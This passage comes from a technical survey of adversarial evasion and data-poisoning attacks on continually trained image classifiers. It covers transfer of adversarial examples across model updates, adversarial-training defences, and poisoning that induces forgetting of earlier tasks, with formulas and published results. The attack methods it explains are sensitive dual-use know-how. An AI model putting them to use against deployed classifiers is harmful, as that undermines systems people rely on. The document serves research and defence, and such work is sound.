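The best time to attack depends on what the attacker counts as harm. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) separates a semi-online setting, in which only the final model matters, from a fully-online setting, in which the model's performance matters throughout. Suppose the attacker can poison one of three tasks and $h$ is 1. Poisoning the last task leaves the final parameter at 0.5, while poisoning the first leaves it at 0.125, so an attacker who cares about the final model does better to wait. But if harm adds up over time, poisoning the first task gives $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875$, compared with 0.5 for the last. In the paper's experiments, attacks designed for a stream did significantly better than an attack that ignored that the data arrived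 online.

An attacker usually does not know what data will come next. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* compares two realistic attackers with a clairvoyant one that knows the data distribution in advance. One realistic attacker plans ahead using a model of the process, and the other uses reinforcement learning, which finds a good strategy by trial and error without such a model. Both performed nearly as well as the clairvoyant attacker, which suggests that an attacker in that setting loses little by not knowing what data will come.

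Planning an attack may be harder in continual learning. As Liu and Ditzler note, work on poisoning data streams assumes that all the data come from the same distribution, so an attacker can learn about future data from past data. In continual learning, the next task may contain classes that have never appeared before. Each step of the control problem is also a whole training run on a task, which takes far more computation to simulate than an update on one small batch.

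Hu and Duan bring the control view to continual learning by adding a second player. The defender chooses the regularisation matrix $H_t$, the attacker chooses the perturbation, and what one gains the other loses. In the toy learner, a shift in the data moves the parameter by $1/(1+h)$ times its size. For a model with many parameters, they approximate the corresponding factor by

$$\left(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L_t + H_t\right)^{+} \nabla^2_{\theta Z} L_t$$

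The first part is the (pseudo)inverse of the loss curvature plus the stiffness, and the second measures how strongly the training gradient responds to changes in the data $Z$. To choose the most harmful noise, the attacker also needs the summed curvature of the losses on all tasks so far. Hu and Duan suggest estimating these quantities from the current model with standard approximations. But estimating a loss's curvature requires data as well as the model, and their attacker has data only from the current task.

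## How well do test-time attacks work on a continually trained model?

The simplest way to attack a continual learner is to apply standard evasion attacks to a snapshot of the model taken after it finishes a task. Khan and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) did this with learners trained on MNIST using published code and settings. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

### Attacks on undefended learners

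The clearest results are for iCaRL, the only method Khan and colleagues tested in the class-incremental setting, where the learner started with two digits and added one more with each task. After the last task, it classified 90.4% of clean digits correctly. Untargeted attacks cut its accuracy to 0.5% with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), 3.7% with PGD and 0.1% with the Carlini and Wagner attack. In the domain-incremental setting, seven methods classified between 66.3% and 96.4% of clean digits correctly. FGSM cut the accuracy of all seven to 1.0% or less, and PGD cut it to between 3.0% and 18.8%.

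Targeted attacks on iCaRL reduced accuracy to 8.8%, 27.8% and 10.0% for the same three methods. The last figure matches what a completely successful attack would produce, because about a tenth of the digits already belong to whichever class the attacker chooses. Under PGD, the model misclassified 72.2% of the digits, but it is unclear how many received the label the attacker wanted, because the paper reports only accuracy.

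The task-incremental results are ambiguous because the figures under attack could be either reductions in accuracy or the accuracy that remained. The captions call them reductions. That cannot be right for the other two settings, where a reduction of 0.1 points would mean that the attack had failed, but it may be right here. For EWC, the table lists a clean accuracy of 98.5%, then 23.6% for the fast gradient sign method, 63.1% for PGD and 98.5% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The last attack therefore either destroyed all the accuracy or had no effect. Reading the figures as reductions puts the attacks in their usual order of strength, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

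PGD also did less damage than the one-step attack to every method in the domain- and class-incremental settings. With the same budget and enough steps, PGD should do at least as much damage, so the two attacks were probably configured differently. The paper gives no value for $\varepsilon$. The results show that an attacker can make these models fail, but not reliably which methods are more robust.

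Khan and colleagues also report that tasks learned earlier were more vulnerable than recent ones. They support this with plots of accuracy by class but give no figures per task. Forgetting alone could produce the same pattern, since a model that misclassifies many clean images of an old task will score lower on that task under attack. A test of the claim would count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and would vary which digits the model learned first.

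### Comparison with joint training

Khan and colleagues conclude from these results that continual learning methods show "heightened vulnerability" to adversarial attacks. But they did not attack a network trained on all the digits at once, so they had no baseline. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown on MNIST that ordinary networks fail in the same way.

In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared jointly and continually trained networks under attack. They used Split-CIFAR10, which divides CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and attacked with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. A network trained jointly on all the data classified 91.8% of images correctly when they were clean and 0.0% under attack. Their main continual learner used experience replay, which stores a random sample of earlier examples to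 replay during training. In the class-incremental setting with 200 stored examples, it scored 48.8% on clean images and 0.3% under attack. With 5,120 stored examples, it scored 83.3% and 0.1%.

Continual training therefore lowered clean accuracy, but it could not make the undefended model less robust than the jointly trained one, which already had no robustness. Using a smaller attack budget or measuring the smallest change that flips each prediction might still reveal a difference.

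In *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, Bunzel and Schwarte (2025) also attacked a class-incremental learner on CIFAR-10, using the fast gradient sign method and PGD. They found that adversarial examples made during training mostly still worked at later steps. Adversarial training adapted to continual learning improved robustness to specific attacks by about 30% on average, but it lowered accuracy on clean inputs and risked overfitting to the adversarial examples.

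### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the training images with the worst versions of them that an attacker could produce. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation, which PGD solves approximately, is an evasion attack on the current parameters. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. In the toy classifier example, the worst perturbation lowered the input's score from 0.4 to $-0.2$. Adversarial training computes the loss at $-0.2$, so it keeps changing the weights even though the clean input is already classified correctly.

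A continual learner with a memory $\mathcal{M}$ can use the same objective on examples from both the current task and the memory, $D_t \cup \mathcal{M}$. In the version Mi and colleagues tested, each training step takes a batch from each source, runs PGD on both batches against the current parameters, and trains on the perturbed images. The memory holds clean images, so the learner recomputes their perturbations every time it replays them.

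Storing the perturbed images instead would save computation, but further training may make the perturbations harmless, because PGD finds them for one set of parameters. A change in one weight had this effect in the toy classifier. Replaying such images would do little to train the learner against its current weaknesses.

An alternative is joint adversarial training, which retrains the model on all the data. According to the supplement to *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, this took 1,787 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) on a single graphics card, compared with 356 seconds for adversarial training with replay.

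Few papers combine adversarial robustness with continual learning. Mi and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with the first attempt, which joined adversarial training to learning without forgetting. That method needed a large amount of unlabelled data, and the main source of that data has since been withdrawn over privacy violations. *SHIELD* (2026), which presents a defence that uses one network to generate another's parameters, still describes work on both problems together as rare.

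### Forgetting how to resist an attack

A model can forget its robustness even if its classes never change. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) demonstrated this with tasks that used the same images in different forms: clean, altered by the fast gradient sign method, or altered by PGD. On CIFAR-10, a network trained first on PGD examples and then on clean images ended with 83.6% accuracy on clean images but only 15.2% under PGD. Joint training on both gave 72.6% and 44.9%.

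A milder change of training data had a similar effect. A network trained on PGD examples and then on examples from the one-step attack had 17.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.6% for joint training. Forgetting may not explain all of this loss, because training on one-step examples can leave a network vulnerable to PGD even without an earlier task. In another test, both tasks used PGD, with budgets of 8/255 and 80/255. A network trained on the stronger attack and then on the weaker one had 10.9% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 36.6% for joint training.

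Zhou and Hua's defence, anisotropic and isotropic replay (AIR), stores no old data. Instead, it alters the current adversarial images to make stand-ins for earlier examples. The isotropic part adds random noise and then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases the image, which breaks up the attack's pattern without changing what the image shows. The anisotropic part blends pairs of images. AIR penalises the new model when its outputs on either kind of stand-in differ from the previous model's, much as learning without forgetting does with unaltered images. Another loss term aligns the new model's outputs on the adversarial images with its outputs on their stand-ins.

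In the sequence from PGD to clean images, AIR kept 41.2% accuracy under PGD and reached 77.0% on clean images. A simpler baseline that reuses the first task's features scored 45.5% under PGD and 75.0% on clean images. AIR's advantage was more consistent across sequences. However, the setting gives the learner the identity of each attack in both training and testing, which a real attacker would not provide.

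Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, explain this kind of forgetting theoretically. They prove that the difference in a model's robustness to two attacks has a bound that depends on how far each attack moves the model's raw class scores. If the scores barely move under either attack, the model must be similarly robust to both. They therefore penalise large movements in the scores, and report that this improved robust accuracy in experiments with more than 100 combinations of attacks.

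### New classes and a small memory

When the classes change as well, the learner has to retain both its old classes and its robustness. Mi and colleagues measured both in adversarially trained learners and found a gap between joint training and experience replay that could not be seen in undefended models. On Split-CIFAR10, joint training reached 50.9% accuracy under PGD, while experience replay in the class-incremental setting reached 17.9% with 200 stored examples and 27.3% with 5,120.

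Part of the gap is ordinary forgetting. Adversarial training without replay reached 19.3% on clean images and 15.7% under PGD, as we would expect from a model that knows only the last two of the ten classes. Storing 200 examples added about 9 points of accuracy on clean images but only about 2 under PGD. If both learners did equally well on the last task, the learner with 200 examples averaged roughly 11% on clean images from the four earlier tasks and 3% on attacked ones. An attacker who can choose which images to alter would succeed more often than average by choosing images from old classes.

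The task-incremental setting separates loss of clean accuracy from loss of robustness more clearly, because the learner only has to choose between the two classes of a known task. Mi and colleagues define forgetting as the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. With 5,120 stored examples, the adversarially trained learner forgot 2.6 points of clean accuracy and 19.3 points of accuracy under PGD. With 200 stored examples, it forgot 10.2 and 36.9 points, respectively. Testing the learner with 5,120 examples only on clean images would reveal almost none of its loss of robustness.

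Adversarial training also increases forgetting on clean images. When Mi and colleagues added it in the class-incremental setting, forgetting rose from 60.0 to 80.6 points with 200 stored examples and from 15.4 to 37.7 points with 5,120.

They trace this to the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For any wrong class, the gradient with respect to the raw score equals the probability $p_i$ that the model gives that class, so training pushes the score down in proportion to $p_i$. An attack on an image from the new task raises the probabilities of wrong classes, including old ones. If the model gives an old class a probability of 0.1 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one, training on the altered image pushes that class's score down six times as hard. Over many images, the model learns to avoid predicting the old classes. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Mi and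 colleagues add that adversarial training on the stored examples alone reduces forgetting. The harm comes from applying it to the new data, which greatly outnumber the stored examples.

Mi and colleagues also argue that a small memory distorts the adversarial examples. With few old images to learn from, the model overfits them, and its gradients point in different directions from those of a jointly trained model. The two sets of gradients became more similar as the memory grew. This trend is better evidence for their argument than the low similarity itself, because separately trained networks may have different gradients even if they learned from the same data.

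They call the problem "gradient obfuscation", a term that usually refers to gradients that mislead an attacker and so make a weak model look robust. They use it for gradients that misdirect training, so that the model gains less robustness than it should.

### A defence for learners with a memory

Mi and colleagues' defence has one component for each problem. The first reduces the push against old classes by adjusting the raw scores before computing the loss:

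$$Z'_i = Z_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples of class $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant set by hand. Old classes have only a few stored examples, so $v_i$ is larger for them and their scores drop more. Classes that have not yet appeared in training receive the average adjustment.

Suppose an altered image of a new class has a score of 3 for that class and 2 for an old one, which gives the old class a probability of 27%. If the adjustment subtracts 2 from the old class's score, that probability falls to about 5%, so training pushes the old class down less. For a stored image of the old class with a score of 3 for the old class and 2 for the new one, the same adjustment raises the new class's probability from 27% to 73%, so training pushes the new class down harder and the old one up harder. The adjustment applies only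 during training, and the finished model uses its unadjusted scores.

The second component chooses which images to store. During a ten-step PGD attack, it counts how many steps fool the model, and only images with a count below five can enter the memory. An image that fools the model at almost every step probably lies close to the decision boundary of its task and represents its class poorly. Counting adds almost no computation, because adversarial training already runs the attack.

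Mi and colleagues tested the defence with PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Some of the four use gradients, while at least one, Square, relies only on queries. An image normally counts as robust only if all four fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under any one of them. The table gives the paper's accuracies for class-incremental Split-CIFAR10 after the last task. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image.

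| Training method | Stored examples | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with adversarial training | 200 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| Replay with TRADES | 200 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| Replay with TRADES and the defence | 200 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 18.4 |
| Replay with adversarial training | 5,120 | 61.9 | 27.3 | 26.7 |
| Replay with adversarial training and the defence | 5,120 | 64.3 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
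| Joint adversarial training | All data | 79.3 | 50.9 | Not given |

With 200 stored examples, the defence mainly improved clean accuracy, which was nearly double that of TRADES alone. Part of this improvement reflects a weak baseline, since plain adversarial training did better than TRADES. The defence beat plain adversarial training by less than 2 points under AutoAttack, and results varied by about 1 point between random seeds. However, forgetting under PGD was 30.8 points, compared with 65.0 for TRADES, so the learner's robustness was less concentrated in its latest task. With 5,120 examples, the gain under AutoAttack was almost 4 points, well outside the variation between seeds.

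The gains were larger in the task-incremental setting, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.5% to 59.6% with TRADES and 200 stored examples. There was little robustness to preserve on Split-Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes in ten tasks. There, the class-incremental learner with 5,120 stored examples scored 2.2% under AutoAttack without the defence and 2.8% with it.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

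A white-box attacker knows how the defence works and can change the attack to get around it. An evaluation that reuses an attack designed for undefended models may therefore overstate robustness, as happened with defensive distillation until Carlini and Wagner designed a stronger attack. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values blocks the gradient, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation and continue. An attack redesigned for a specific defence is called an adaptive attack. The supplement to *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* agrees that generic attacks alone are not enough, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

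Mi and colleagues' adaptive attack, which computes its perturbations with the same score adjustment that the defence uses during training, was weaker than the standard attack. On class-incremental Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored examples, the model's accuracy on clean images was 43.3%. Under PGD, accuracy was 24.0% with the adjustment and 19.9% without it. Under AutoAttack, it was 41.8% with the adjustment, only slightly below the clean accuracy, and 18.4% without it.

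Mi and colleagues suggest that the adjustment makes the perturbations overfit to the altered scores. A simpler explanation may be that the attack targets a different model from the finished one, which does not use the adjustment. In the example above, the finished model scores the stored image of the old class 3 against 2 and classifies it correctly. With the adjustment, the image scores 1 against 2 and already looks misclassified. AutoAttack normally skips images that already look misclassified, so the finished model receives them unaltered. PGD alters every image, which would explain why it lost much less of its strength.

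Whatever the cause, an attacker who knows the defence would use the standard attack, so the higher figures are not evidence of robustness. The standard figures are fairly credible for this defence because both components act only during training. The trained model is an ordinary network whose gradients the attacker can compute, and AutoAttack is well suited to such networks.

The supplement's tests with RayS, a black-box attack limited to 10,000 queries per image, call for more caution. The learner with TRADES and 200 stored examples had a defence success rate of 7.6% against RayS, compared with an accuracy of 15.5% under AutoAttack. With Mi and colleagues' components added, the success rate was 17.5%, close to the AutoAttack result. If the two measures are comparable, a black-box attack beat the white-box attacks on the baseline, which usually means the baseline's gradients are misleading.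 The baseline would then be less robust than the main results suggest, and the improvement from the added components would be larger.

The task-incremental results have a different anomaly, in that accuracy is often slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and sometimes much higher. For one variant of adversarial training on Split-CIFAR100, with 2,000 stored examples, accuracy is 12.0% under AutoAttack and 4.9% under PGD. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops once any of the 100 classes outscores the true one, while task-incremental predictions are limited to the ten classes in the given task. An attack adapted to this setting would compute its loss over only those ten classes. Until someone runs such an attack, the lower of the two figures is the safer estimate of robustness.

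Zhou and Hua's evaluation leaves more questions unanswered because they tested AIR only with the one-step attack and PGD, which they also used for training. They left out AutoAttack because it is designed for evaluating models and no method exists for training against it. That is a reason not to make it a training task, but they could still have tested the finished model with it.

Neither evaluation adapts the attack to the learning sequence. An attacker could wait for the snapshot that is weakest on a chosen class, or steer old images towards recently learned classes, which a model with a small memory tends to favour. An attacker who can also contribute training data could also target Mi and colleagues' rule for choosing stored images, since an image only has to resist ten steps of PGD well enough to qualify for the memory.

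## Does an adversarial example still work after the model is updated?

An attacker may have full access to a model only once, for example through a leaked copy. That copy goes out of date as the learner trains on further tasks. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, suggested using this as a defence. He reports no benchmark results, but argues that any model that stays fixed after deployment is easy to exploit, because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely.

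An attacker can submit ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submit that image repeatedly. A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after 50 images on average, so it would misclassify more than 99% of 10,000 submissions. Adversarial training does not prevent this, because it generally does not reduce errors on unaltered images.

Goodfellow's simplest remedy is a classifier that memorises every input and refuses to classify any it has seen before. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, which brings the error rate back to 2% or less. But an attacker with white-box access can search for mistakes offline on a private copy, collect 10,000 different ones and submit each once. Every submission succeeds because the defence changes the model's behaviour only on inputs it has already received, so the attacker knows how the model will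 respond to new ones.

He hopes that a more sophisticated defence could succeed in a case he calls "white fading to black box". The attacker would have a full description of the model at one moment, but the model would then change so unpredictably that the description soon became useless. A continual learner also changes after deployment to learn new tasks, but the usual training methods aren't designed to make those changes hard to predict.

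### How much an old attack loses

Suppose the attacker has the toy classifier's old weights, $(1, -2, 3)$, but an update has changed them to $(1, 1, 2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker computes the perturbation $(-0.1, +0.1, -0.1)$ from the old weights. This perturbation changes the updated model's score by $-0.1 + 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.2$. An attacker with the current weights would lower every coordinate by 0.1 and reduce the score by 0.4. An input that scores 0.1 on the updated model therefore changes class under either attack, but an input that scores 0.3 changes class only if the attacker uses the current weights.

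The old attack loses half its effect because one of its three changes now pushes the score the wrong way. If the second weight had risen to 3, the three effects would have cancelled out and left the score unchanged.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives a general rule for attacks that someone prepares on one model and uses on another. For a small perturbation under the $L_2$ norm, the target's loss rises by approximately

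$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \|g_{target}\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

where $g_{target}$ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and $\varphi$ is the angle between that gradient and the one the attacker computed. A white-box attacker has $\cos\varphi = 1$. In the toy example, the cosine between the old and new weights is $5/\sqrt{84} \approx 0.55$, so an $L_2$ attack with the old weights has 55% of the effect of a current one. An update can thus weaken an old attack by turning the gradient or by shortening it. It can also lengthen the gradient, which makes old and current attacks alike more damaging.

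Whether an example still works also depends on how the attacker made it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* notes that examples a model misclassifies with high confidence transfer better than examples that barely cross its decision boundary. For an input that scored 0.4 under the old weights, changing each coordinate by about 0.067 was enough to reach the boundary. An attacker who stopped there would lower the score under the new weights by only 0.13, compared with 0.2 for the full budget.

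### Untargeted attacks carried to later stages

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, measured how well attacks made on an earlier version of a real network work on a later one. Their main benchmark was Split-CIFAR100, in which a model learns 100 classes of small photographs in ten stages of ten classes. The attacker uses an earlier snapshot of the model, and images from the classes it had learned by then, to make untargeted adversarial examples that change each pixel by at most 8/255. The attacker then submits these examples to the final model. An attack counts as successful if the final model classifies the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly, so ordinary forgetting does not inflate the success rate.

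They tested iCaRL, the experience replay variants ER-ACE and ER-AML, and GDumb, which stores examples and trains a network on them from scratch. The table compares attacks built on the first snapshot, taken 90 classes earlier, with attacks built on the final model.

| Success rate (%) | PGD, first snapshot | PGD, final model | AutoAttack, first snapshot | AutoAttack, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
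| iCaRL | 70.2 | 89.1 | 64.8 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | 70.6 | 94.4 | 11.0 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | 84.0 | 82.1 | 44.3 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.6 | 78.3 | 27.3 | 83.5 |

Under PGD, a snapshot trained on only a tenth of the classes was nearly as useful to the attacker as the current model. For ER-ACE, the older snapshot even looks more useful, but the first column covers only images from the ten oldest classes, while the second covers all 100. Attacking the same images with both snapshots would better measure how much using an outdated one weakens the attack.

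AutoAttack was the strongest attack when run on the final model, but its examples transferred worst from earlier versions. This is probably because AutoAttack returns the first altered image that fools the model, which may only just cross the decision boundary, whereas PGD continues for a fixed number of steps. The low transfer figures for AutoAttack should therefore give a defender little reassurance, since an attacker who expects the model to change can choose an attack that transfers better.

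The Split-MNIST results are harder to interpret. With iCaRL, PGD attacks computed on the first snapshot succeeded on 77.4% of digits, compared with 95.3% for attacks computed on the current model. With the other three methods, attacks from earlier snapshots never succeeded on more than 13% of digits, but even current attacks succeeded on less than 19%. That is surprisingly low for undefended networks with a budget of 0.3, since Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack easily fooled such a network on MNIST. Whatever weakened the current attacks probably weakened the older ones too.

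### Why old attacks still work

Kim and Lee give two explanations, which correspond to the two factors in the transfer formula. The first is that successive snapshots resemble each other. On Split-MNIST, they measured the cosine similarity between each earlier model's parameters and the final model's, and how similarly the two models represent the same images. Both similarities rose with each stage, and so did the success of the attacks relative to a current attack.

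Similarity cannot fully explain the success rates, because it is the same in both directions and they are not. With iCaRL on Split-MNIST, attacks made on the fourth snapshot succeeded against the fifth 94.1% of the time, but those made on the fifth succeeded against the fourth only 84.3% of the time. The other three methods showed the same asymmetry. Kim and Lee also suggest that the learner becomes more fragile as it draws finer boundaries between more classes. They found that the average gradient of the loss with respect to the input grew from stage to stage. But a larger gradient does not prove that the boundary is closer. Doubling every weight of the toy classifier doubles both its gradient and every score, so the same perturbations flip the same inputs.

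GDumb is a problem for the first explanation, at least in its simplest form. *GDumb* describes training each model from scratch on only the examples in memory, so GDumb snapshots do not inherit parameters from one another. PGD attacks still transferred from the first GDumb model about as well as from the first iCaRL model. Similar training data may be enough to make two models vulnerable to the same perturbations. However, AutoAttack examples made on the first snapshot succeeded far less often with GDumb than with the other methods, which suggests that inherited parameters may matter more for examples that barely cross the decision boundary. Kim and Lee did not attack the final model with examples from an independently trained network or with random noise of the same size. Either comparison would help show how much of the success depends on having an old snapshot.

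They also tested three forms of adversarial training designed for class-incremental learners. All three lowered the success rates, but the one-step attack from the ninth snapshot still succeeded nearly half the time.

### Attacks that aim at a chosen class

*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that existing adversarial examples often fail after an update. The attacker in this paper wants the model to give every altered image one particular label, such as "road". In one test on CIFAR-100, a recent type of attack kept its success rate above 20% for no more than 30 additional classes.

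They attribute the failures to drift. Learning new classes moves the regions that the model assigns to old ones, so the perturbation that once led to the target class now has the wrong direction or size. Their own attack, SAE, tries to find a single perturbation that almost any model would classify as the target class, which the attacker then adds to every image. The attacker has the first snapshot of the model and the names of all the classes, including those the model has not yet learned, but no training data and no information about the updates.

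The first of SAE's two modules draws on CLIP, a public model that maps images and text into a shared space, where a photograph of a road lies near the word "road". The attacker takes public images from unrelated classes. For an image of a lighthouse, say, the module calculates the direction from the word "lighthouse" to the word "road", and a second direction from "lighthouse" to the average of the other class names. It then adjusts the perturbation to minimise

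$$-\log\frac{s_{road}}{s_{road} + s_{other}}$$

where $s_{road}$ and $s_{other}$ measure how closely the perturbation moves the image in each direction. A second loss term, computed on the first snapshot, keeps the perturbation effective against the actual victim.

The other module discards public images whose features in the first snapshot are too close to those of the target class. A photograph of a bicycle, for example, often also contains a road, which would make the target harder to distinguish from everything else. The module then rotates, rescales, shifts or partly covers the remaining images so that the perturbation does not depend on their details.

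Liu and colleagues tested SAE on nine class-incremental methods and two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs. Each learner started with ten classes and added 90 more in nine updates. They report that SAE improved on earlier attacks by an average of 31.28% after all nine updates. This figure is the difference in percentage points between SAE and the average of six earlier attacks, several of which hardly worked. SAE's lead over the best earlier attack on each dataset was smaller: 50.1% to 32.5% on CIFAR-100, and 29.7% to 20.8% on ImageNet-100.

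These figures average the success rate over all ten stages, including the first, when the attacker still has the current model, so they also don't measure success at the end of the sequence. Without the first stage, SAE's average was 35.5%. The attack's success also depended heavily on the target class. Averaged over five learning methods on CIFAR-100, it succeeded 87.2% of the time for "bicycle" and 18.2% for "cloud".

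When Liu and colleagues removed both modules and used only the first snapshot's gradients, the success rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 50.1% to 21.6%. Most of the difference came from the CLIP module. So much of SAE's durability comes from general knowledge about images, which still applies after the victim model learns something new.

### Reconciling the two results

Both papers divide CIFAR-100 into ten stages of ten classes and include attacks from the first snapshot, so the amount of new data does not explain their disagreement. The perturbation budget does not explain it either, because Liu and colleagues report lower success rates despite allowing changes of up to 32/255, four times Kim and Lee's limit. With iCaRL, Kim and Lee's PGD attack from the first snapshot fooled the final model 70.2% of the time, while SAE averaged 36.5%.

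Targeted and untargeted attacks probably differ after an update mainly in what counts as success. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the old model scores "dog" at 2 and "cat" at 1. After an update that adds foxes, the model scores the same photograph at 2 for "fox", 1.5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". An untargeted attack has still worked, because the answer is wrong, but an attack targeting "dog" has failed. Each new class adds another wrong answer that counts as success for an untargeted attack. A targeted attack still needs one particular answer, and the update may have moved the region of inputs that produces it.

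Liu and colleagues accept this distinction and exclude untargeted attacks from their study because, they argue, a large enough perturbation can mislead updated models anyway. Bunzel and Schwarte's finding that most adversarial examples still worked at later steps is consistent with this. But SAE must also find one perturbation for all images, while Kim and Lee's attacker computes a new one for each, and the two papers' averages cover different stages. Nobody has yet run both kinds of attack on the same sequence of snapshots with the same budget, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

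### Is updating a defence?

Updating a model is at best a partial defence against an attacker who has an old copy. The update makes it harder to force a specific wrong answer, but it does little to stop an attacker who only needs the model to be wrong.

An adversarial example may still work even after all the model's parameters are replaced. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied a case where an attacker steals a classifier and the owner then deploys a new version trained from scratch for the same task. Targeted attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the stolen version and 86.6% on its replacement. These attacks lost less of their effectiveness than those in Liu and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the new version had to recognise exactly the same classes.

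Retraining helped more in a test on a file-type classifier that Google uses in Gmail's malware detection. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that retraining with a different random seed cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 35%. However, attackers who prepared their examples on several substitute models at once regained most of the lost success rate.

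A continual learner is also at a disadvantage when it is updated, because its training is designed to preserve behaviour that the attacker already knows. On CIFAR-100, SAE averaged 9.4% against a learner trained with no protection against forgetting, but that learner's clean accuracy was 26.2%. SAE averaged 85.3% against PodNet, which uses the previous model's outputs to guide its training. PodNet's clean accuracy was lower than that of most other methods, so accuracy alone does not predict how long an attack will last. How closely a method preserves the old model's responses may matter more.

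A model's decision boundary has to stay near the true one for the model to perform well on ordinary inputs, which limits how far and how fast the boundary can move. Goodfellow therefore doubted that changing the model would be a sufficient defense on its own. He suggested also limiting the number of queries and letting the model decline suspicious inputs.

Shan and colleagues built a defence of the second kind by keeping the stolen versions as detectors. An adversarial example usually fits the version on which the attacker made it better than it fits the replacement. Their filter takes the label $y$ that the new model gives an input and rejects the input if

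$$L(\theta_{new}, x, y) - L(\theta_{old}, x, y) \ge \tau$$

for any stolen version, where the threshold $\tau$ depends on how many false alarms the owner will accept. With 5% false alarms, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks after one theft. The owner could recover from about seven to ten thefts before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time.

A continual learner could keep its old snapshots for the same purpose, but forgetting might cause many more false alarms because the filter relies on both versions having similar losses on ordinary inputs. In Shan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the loss differences on such inputs stayed below 0.5. If an old snapshot gives a clean image's correct label a probability of 0.99, and the current model, having partly forgotten the task, gives it 0.5, the losses are 0.01 and 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would reject the image as an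 attack, although the current model still classifies it correctly.

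## How can poisoned data make a learner forget earlier tasks?

A continual learner uses the same parameters for old and new tasks, so an attacker who controls the data for a new task can make the learner perform worse on an old one. The attacker doesn't have to change the old task's data, which the learner may have already discarded. The attack works only through the next update, so it has no equivalent against a fixed model. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024.

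EWC with a single parameter $\theta$ is enough to show the effect. Suppose the old task has the loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and the learner has reached its optimum, 0. The new task has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, which pulls the parameter towards $a$, and EWC adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$. After training on the new task, the parameter and the old task's loss are

$$\theta = \frac{a}{1+\lambda}, \qquad L_{old} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{1+\lambda}\right)^2$$

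With $\lambda = 4$ and clean data that give $a = 1$, the parameter moves to 0.2 and the old loss rises to 0.02. If the attacker alters the new data so that $a = 3$, the parameter moves to 0.6 and the old loss rises to 0.18, nine times its value with clean data.

The defender can resist this attack by raising $\lambda$, and needs $\lambda = 14$ to hold the old loss at 0.02. But with this higher $\lambda$, the learner stops at 0.067 on clean data, and its loss on the new task is about 0.44 instead of 0.32. That loss was 0.5 before training, so the learner now improves only about a third as much on the new task. The higher $\lambda$ limits learning on every clean task, even if no one attacks.

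With more than one parameter, the increase in the old loss depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length. Let the old loss be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$. EWC assigns each parameter an importance of 1 and ignores how they interact, so the penalty is the same for a move to $(0.2, -0.2)$ as for a move to $(0.2, 0.2)$. The first move leaves the old loss at 0, while the second raises it to 0.08. An attacker who can steer the update may therefore do more harm without increasing the penalty.

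### Imitating a wrong label

The crudest way to make a learner forget a task is to add some of that task's images, with wrong labels, to the training data for later tasks. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022), Li and Ditzler trained a network with one shared output layer on handwritten digits, then on clothing, then on Japanese characters. When they added mislabelled digits to the later tasks at a rate of 10%, an EWC learner's accuracy on digits fell from 66.7% to 4.8%. However, anyone who looked through the clothing data would notice the digits.

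Their own attack aims for the same effect with clean labels, and PACOL, which Liu and Ditzler published in 2023, develops it further. Both start from what a mislabelled old image does to the parameters. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate $\eta$, one step on the new data and the mislabelled image is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{new}, y_{new}) - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_{old}, y_{wrong})$$

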